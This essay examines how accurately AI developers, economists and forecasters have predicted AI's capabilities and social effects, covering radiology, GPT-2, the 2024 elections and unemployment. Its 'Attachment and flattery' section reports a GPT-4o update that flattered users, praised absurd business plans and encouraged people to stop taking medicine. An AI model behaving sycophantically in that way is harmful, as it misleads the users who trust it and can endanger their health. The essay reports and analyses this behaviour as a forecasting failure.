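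If Karger and colleagues are right, most of the disagreement among economists would remain even if a builder told them exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030. That supports the critics who say builders have the wrong expertise. But the economists couldn't settle the question with their own knowledge either, because most of the variance was uncertainty they admitted. Tyler Cowen could fairly cite this as support for his doubts about everyone's forecasts.

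AI experts disagreed even more about jobs. Differences in what they expected within a given scenario accounted for 62% of the variance in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, compared with 40% among economists.

Nobody knows yet which of these opinions were right, because the forecasts are for 2030 and 2050. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn everyone towards the historical average. If growth in 2030 is close to 2.5%, every group will look equally accurate.

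### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey cannot show whether people learn from events, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel that answers new questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to track the expectations of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and the public. Builders are again a minority. In the first three rounds, 76 people from industry took part, and 20 of them worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

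In February 2026 the panel made the same forecasts again in a shorter version of the survey about the economy. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress.

| Group | Growth, Karger and colleagues | Growth, panel | Labour force participation, Karger and colleagues | Labour force participation, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 4.0% | 55% | 55% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 6.0% | 54% | 52% |
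| Computer scientists | Not a separate group | 5.5% | Not a separate group | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.4% | 55% | 56% |
| Public | 4.5% | 5.0% | 58% | 60% |

People who work on AI expected higher growth than economists did in both surveys, so the difference is probably real. On the panel, they also expected more people to leave the labour force. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the figure in the other survey. Yet the economists in the two surveys made similar forecasts for the economy, which again suggests that opinions about AI are only loosely connected to opinions about its effects.

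These probabilities need some caution because, as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the panel's scenario question asked how panelists would later judge AI progress, not how much progress there would be. Someone might be sure progress will be rapid but expect many panelists to say otherwise. The institute corrected its description of the question and said its main findings still stood.

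The panel's experts have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The model reached 33% about four years earlier than the experts predicted, but it solved only about three more problems than they expected for 2026, which is weak evidence for judging forecasters.

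AI also progressed faster than expected in the spring. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks a system can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best result at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's November report gives lengths of up to 27 hours, but these are for a new set of tasks and a 50% success rate, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

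Forecasters also sometimes expect too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software. The best score at the start was 72%, and some forecasters expected it to approach 90% because scores often rise fast at that stage. It ended the year at about 80%. These were different forecasters, but their error shows that always raising the experts' figures would not be safe.

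Superforecasters' expectations for AI seem to be catching up with specialists', and on some questions have passed them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked specialists, superforecasters and the public to compare AI's importance in 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Over nine months, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. By then, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks by 2028, two years earlier than specialists did. The specialists' lead on AI in the 2022 tournament may therefore have been temporary.

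The same survey found clearer differences on questions about society. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters. Nobody can score these answers for accuracy without an agreed measure of a meaningful relationship, so they show only how hopeful each group was.

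Other rounds have asked questions with definite answers, such as what share of new staff at the 15 largest technology companies will have a year of experience or less in 2040. The share was about 7% in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Experts expected it to be 7.8% in 2040, and superforecasters expected 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked about democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar question about AI and dictatorship, but without a date or a measure.

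The tenth round, in June and July 2026, moved from risks to benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference. Many forecasters wrote that poverty and weak health services, more than a lack of new medicines, keep these diseases deadly. A biologist who builds AI for drug discovery might be slower to think of that than a doctor in a poor country.

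Forecasters also thought AI would have little effect on life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups expected about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 however AI developed. They noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic had hardly changed the average. Their forecasts follow the simple rule of predicting no change, which has a good record so far.

Many of the panel's questions about society have dates in 2030 or later, so the institute won't know for years which group answered them best. Meanwhile, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models are about six months behind. These systems give journalists and governments a cheap alternative to builders and superforecasters for questions such as who will win an election.

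Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and many questions about a technology's social effects are conditional. They are hard to learn from because a forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met. In 2030, only one of the three scenarios will best match the state of AI. If it is the moderate one, nobody will find out whether the economists or the AI experts were right about growth under rapid progress. Researchers could get more evidence by asking about smaller changes that happen often, such as what a hospital's staffing will look like a year after it adopts a particular AI system. With hundreds of hospitals, some would adopt the system each year, and researchers could compare the developers' forecasts with those of nurses, economists and superforecasters.

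## How AI developers' predictions have turned out

The heads of AI companies make their predictions in interviews, essays and product announcements, usually without stating a probability. They seldom enter forecasting tournaments. The deadlines for some of their predictions have passed, so those predictions can now be checked, starting with the ones about what AI would be able to do.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities

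In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself against 18 months of AI progress. He had published his expectations for AI in March 2025 and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that August, so he could compare his answers with other people's on the same questions.

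He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, he wrote, a listener who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
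| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecaster was even further from the first two results. He thinks he went wrong by expecting the rapid progress that began in 2024 to slow partway back to its old rate, and by misreading percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

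The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, 28 years before that date. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Many of the researchers in the survey also build AI systems, so the forecast people hear depends heavily on which builders they ask.

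Todd's verdict on company leaders is lenient, since a prediction for six months ahead that takes 18 has taken three times as long as promised. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, four were misses and one was a hit. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's about computer code. The hit was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not run an AI company and had put the chance at only "at least 16%". But five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones.

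Both verdicts can be right, because the site counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October he said this was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. It was not true of software in general, so he was roughly right about his own firm but wrong about how quickly others would follow.

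Other scores fall between these. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario, which a former OpenAI researcher co-wrote. At that rate, a change expected in 12 months would take about 18. Todd puts the later figure at 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

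In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the median forecasts came close to the results on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, although they were far too low on revenue. It is therefore a little too strong to say that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Also, when progress is unusually fast, the people who expected the most will seem better at forecasting than they are. If progress had been slow for eighteen months, the superforecasters would have seemed better at it than the executives.

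Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, even though they had underestimated the technology and its sales.

### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made the best-known forecast of a social effect at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He compared radiology to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted by Inside Story. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten and that there were plenty of radiologists already. His deadline was 2021 or, at the latest, 2026.

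Both dates have passed, and the United States has more radiologists than it had then. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number of practising radiologists rose 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, only slightly faster than the population. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports a 17% rise between 2014 and 2023 among radiologists who treat patients on Medicare, the government insurance scheme for older people. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 and that more than 1,400 vacancies had been open for over 60 days. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

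The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice went beyond it because it also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals buy software and how many scans doctors order.

This distinction is fair, but Hinton was also partly wrong about diagnosis. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

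Even a model that works everywhere would not do the whole job. A 2012 study that followed radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that work and demand stayed the same, a hospital would need about two-thirds as many radiologists, not none. Demand has not stayed the same, either. Doctors order more scans when results come back faster, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. (The economist David Cutler thinks falling use of scans has limited the shortage of radiologists, but Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, describes a reply that his main evidence stops in 2016.)

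Rules have also kept people reading scans. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, claims AI could already replace a great many radiologists. If he is right, Hinton's remaining error was mostly to misjudge law and insurance.

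The best trial so far supports a more modest forecast than Hinton's. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to have their breast scans read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and assigned each scan to one radiologist or two. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% rarer with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

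An earlier analysis of the same trial found that the software cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per scan to roughly 1.1. AI therefore replaced much of the radiologists' labour on this task, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the trial did not test the software working alone.

Outsiders did little better at the time. Gans, an economist, found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it in 2016. Two years later, in *Prediction Machines*, he and two other economists listed five roles that people would keep, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the software. They did not say whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles, so they avoided Hinton's mistake but did not forecast the shortage. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy expert, said in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's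 *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025).

All of them could have consulted the record of an earlier kind of software for reading breast scans. American clinics adopted it after it did well in trials, and by 2010 it was helping with about 74% of the country's mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those using it ordered 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. Someone who knew this history had good reason in 2016 to expect a long delay between a good test result and a useful product.

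According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been right about the direction but wrong about the speed. He now expects radiologists to work with AI. His remark was wrong as a forecast that the profession would stop needing recruits by 2026.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

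On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent text, and withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications". In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Dario Amodei and other OpenAI developers listed four misuses they could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). They gave no dates or probabilities and said they were not sure that withholding the model was the right decision.

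Many academic specialists in language software thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Jeremy Howard, who was outside the company but had helped invent some of the methods behind such models, disagreed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He was "sure it will be used maliciously", most likely by a foreign government expanding its disinformation campaigns. He estimated that another group would need at least a couple of months to train a copy, at a cost of about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Two computer science graduates of Brown University released a copy in August 2019 and put the cost at about $50,000.

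OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It noted that it could not see every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably. The prediction about misuse has held up well. In May 2024 the company said it had stopped five covert campaigns, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm, that had used its newer models to write comments and articles. None of the campaigns seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using the models.

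The feared harm did not appear with GPT-2 itself. The warning may have been about language models in general, and all four misuses have happened with those. But the developers gave no date or scale, so the warning is too vague to score: almost any amount of spam would have proved them right. They deserve credit for predicting the direction, and Howard deserves slightly more for naming the likely culprit and the price.

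GPT-2's developers also left schools off their list, though they counted writing assistants among the benefits. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students were submitting essays it had written, and in January 2023 New York City blocked the chatbot on school computers. A secondary school teacher shown GPT-2 in 2019 might well have thought of students using it for homework before thinking of foreign propaganda.

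### The 2024 elections

AI developers were more specific about elections. In August 2023 Sam Altman wrote on X that he was nervous about AI's effect on future elections, at least until everyone got used to it. He expected "personalized 1:1 persuasion", combined with realistic fake media, to be a powerful force. Eric Schmidt had told CNBC that June that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material.

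Many non-builders agreed. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, about 1,500 experts and leaders ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most serious global risk for the next two years. But in October 2023, the social scientists Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people gave them little attention, so adding more would change little.

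In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-generated items that spread widely during that summer's British, French and European elections, and no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of that year's American election. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

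Schmidt's forecast can now be judged, and it was wrong as far as anyone can measure, though "a mess" leaves some room for argument. Altman's has no deadline, so it is too vague to score. His claim about persuasion was more accurate than the election results suggest. In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, likely Trump voters who talked with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. But the participants had signed up for a study, and few voters in the real campaign had a reason to argue with a candidate's chatbot.

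Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best forecast here. They reached it by thinking about readers, whose attention was already scarce. All they needed to know about AI was that it would make fakes cheaper and more convincing. But they were in the minority among outsiders, and a journalist who followed the majority of experts in early 2024 would have expected roughly what Schmidt expected.

### Amodei on unemployment

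In an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast is still unresolved. Taken literally, his claim that this "could" happen can't be proved wrong by any unemployment figure, but it is fair to read him as calling it a serious possibility.

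Economists were much calmer. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Other builders also disagreed with Amodei. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang has since argued that people who predicted the end of radiology confused one task with a whole job.

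The American unemployment rate has hardly moved so far and was still below 5% in the spring of 2026. If the labour force is 170 million people and the rate is 4.5%, more than nine million additional people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10%.

The evidence about young workers is more worrying. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier they had found a relative decline of 13%. But the new paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The 19% gap is a relative measure, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs grew from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19%, but employment in exposed jobs would have fallen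 by only 10%.

The gap is also small compared with Amodei's figure. If 2.5 million Americans of that age would have worked in the most exposed jobs without AI, and 19% of them were now unemployed because of it, those 475,000 people would add about 0.3 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it found no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Interest rates, trade and a general reluctance to recruit could explain part of the decline in all three countries.

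This pattern fits the first half of Amodei's warning better than the second. Employers seem to be adjusting by not hiring beginners, the group he had singled out as vulnerable, and mass unemployment has not followed. The unemployment rate alone won't be enough to judge the forecast in 2030, because it leaves out graduates who give up looking for work or return to university. Whoever judges it should also check the share of young graduates who have jobs, and decide before 2030 which jobs count as "entry-level white-collar".

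### Attachment and flattery

A list of failed predictions leaves out effects that nobody at a company predicted. People's emotional attachment to chatbots seems at first to be one. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and admitted that withdrawing GPT-4o so suddenly had been a mistake.

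A recent precedent came in February 2023, when the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped it from engaging in erotic conversation and many users grieved in public. A much older one was ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in 1966. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. A decade later he wrote that he had not realised how a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

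Weizenbaum became a famous critic of AI, but he was a builder, and he said he discovered the effect by watching people use what he had made. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the same university, is a better example of an outsider. After years of watching children and old people with robotic toys and pets, she warned in *Alone Together* (2011) that people would accept companionship from machines because it was easier than friendship. She gave no date or number, so her warning can't be scored, but she published it 11 years before ChatGPT.

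Some people inside the companies also anticipated that users might become attached to chatbots. Researchers at DeepMind discussed the danger of treating chatbots as human in a 2021 report. In August 2024 OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the risks of GPT-4o, after early testers said things to the model that suggested a bond. Yet when OpenAI removed the model a year later, it apparently did not expect users' reaction.

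Small tests are bad at revealing how many people a rare problem will affect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a trial with 100 people would have about a 14% chance of including even one such person (1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰), while 800 million weekly users would include about 1.2 million.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, has a similar history. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work for an AI company, warned in 2021 that this kind of training could produce "sycophants". In 2022 researchers at Anthropic measured the tendency and found it stronger in larger models. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised absurd business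 plans and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and said it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had felt the update was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it.

Usage data usually gives builders an advantage, but here it misled them because users' approval was the source of the problem. A psychologist without access to the model could have said that people enjoy flattery and that it can harm them.

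### Which step the forecasters got wrong

| Forecast | Deadline | Status | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: stop training radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Settled, wrong | All three steps: abilities in real hospitals, slow adoption, and growing demand for scans |
| OpenAI: malicious use of language models | None | Too vague | GPT-2 was too weak; later models were not |
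| Schmidt: AI will make the elections a mess | November 2024 | Settled, apparently wrong | Social response: voters paid little attention |
| Altman: AI persuasion will be a powerful force in elections | None | Too vague | Adoption so far: few voters talk to campaign chatbots |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Settled, wrong outside some firms | Adoption |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | Open | Not yet known |

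Of the predictions now known to be wrong, only Hinton's, the oldest, was even partly about what AI could do. Since about 2023, AI's abilities have generally arrived when company leaders predicted or slightly later, and far earlier than most other people expected. The errors are now about what happens after AI gains an ability, as critics of builders would predict.

Adoption does not always lag, however. Forecasters underestimated both AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help, and people and firms adopted the products faster than superforecasters expected. But the economy as a whole changed little. Hospitals, voters and employers either ignored the new tools or used them in ways that left most existing arrangements in place. This is evidence against the assumption that fast adoption must soon produce large effects.

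Attachment and flattery are harder to fit into this explanation. They require only one person with a phone, with no change in law, new business procedures or approval from an insurer. By the earlier three-factor calculation, builders should forecast such effects best, since their product works and people use it at once. They did badly anyway, because they lacked knowledge about loneliness and vanity. Working closely with the technology helps builders forecast a fast effect only if the effect depends on what the technology can do, as it does when an AI system breaks into a computer.

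The sample is small and, like the lists of famous blunders, it favours forecasts that failed memorably, as Hinton's did.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Developers can reply that a warning is meant to prevent the harm it predicts. If OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 made people more careful, or Altman's worry about elections led companies to act, it would be a success that little of the predicted harm occurred.

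The reply is reasonable in principle, and in some cases we can check it, most simply by looking at places where nobody acted on the warning. Governments and companies spent enormous sums repairing software before the year 2000, when many computers were expected to misread the date. Little went wrong, and the repairs deserve much of the credit. But Italy started late and spent much less, and little went wrong there either, so the danger was probably smaller than the most dire warnings suggested.

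GPT-2 is a fairly clean test case because OpenAI first withheld the full model, then released it in November 2019, although a copy had been available since August. If withholding the model had prevented a wave of fake news, the wave should have come in 2020. No large one did, so the model was probably too weak to cause one. The delay may still have been worthwhile as practice, because OpenAI did not know this in advance.

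The elections are harder to judge. Twenty technology companies signed an agreement in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. These steps probably stopped some fakes. But free image generators without such limits were available throughout the campaign, and people who wanted to deceive voters could edit an old video instead. Researchers could learn more by comparing elections where the companies enforced their rules strictly with elections where they did not, such as those in languages their filters handle badly.

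Hinton's remark could have worsened the shortage of radiologists that now makes him look wrong, though it could not have prevented what it predicted. If many students had followed his advice, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists by the early 2020s. The New Republic published an essay by a young doctor who knew people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like his. But the number of American training positions in radiology rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, so most of the profession ignored him.

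Amodei's warning can be tested in May 2030, but he would have to say beforehand which measures could keep unemployment below 10%, such as paying firms to retrain staff or taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. If no large country has adopted such measures by then and unemployment is still around 5%, his warning did not prevent the crisis, because nobody acted on it. If only some countries have adopted them, economists can compare the two groups, allowing for how much AI each country uses. The warning's effect will be harder to judge if employers respond on their own by giving staff more work instead of dismissing them. Some may do so because of what Amodei said and others because it is more profitable, and the employment figures will look the same either way.
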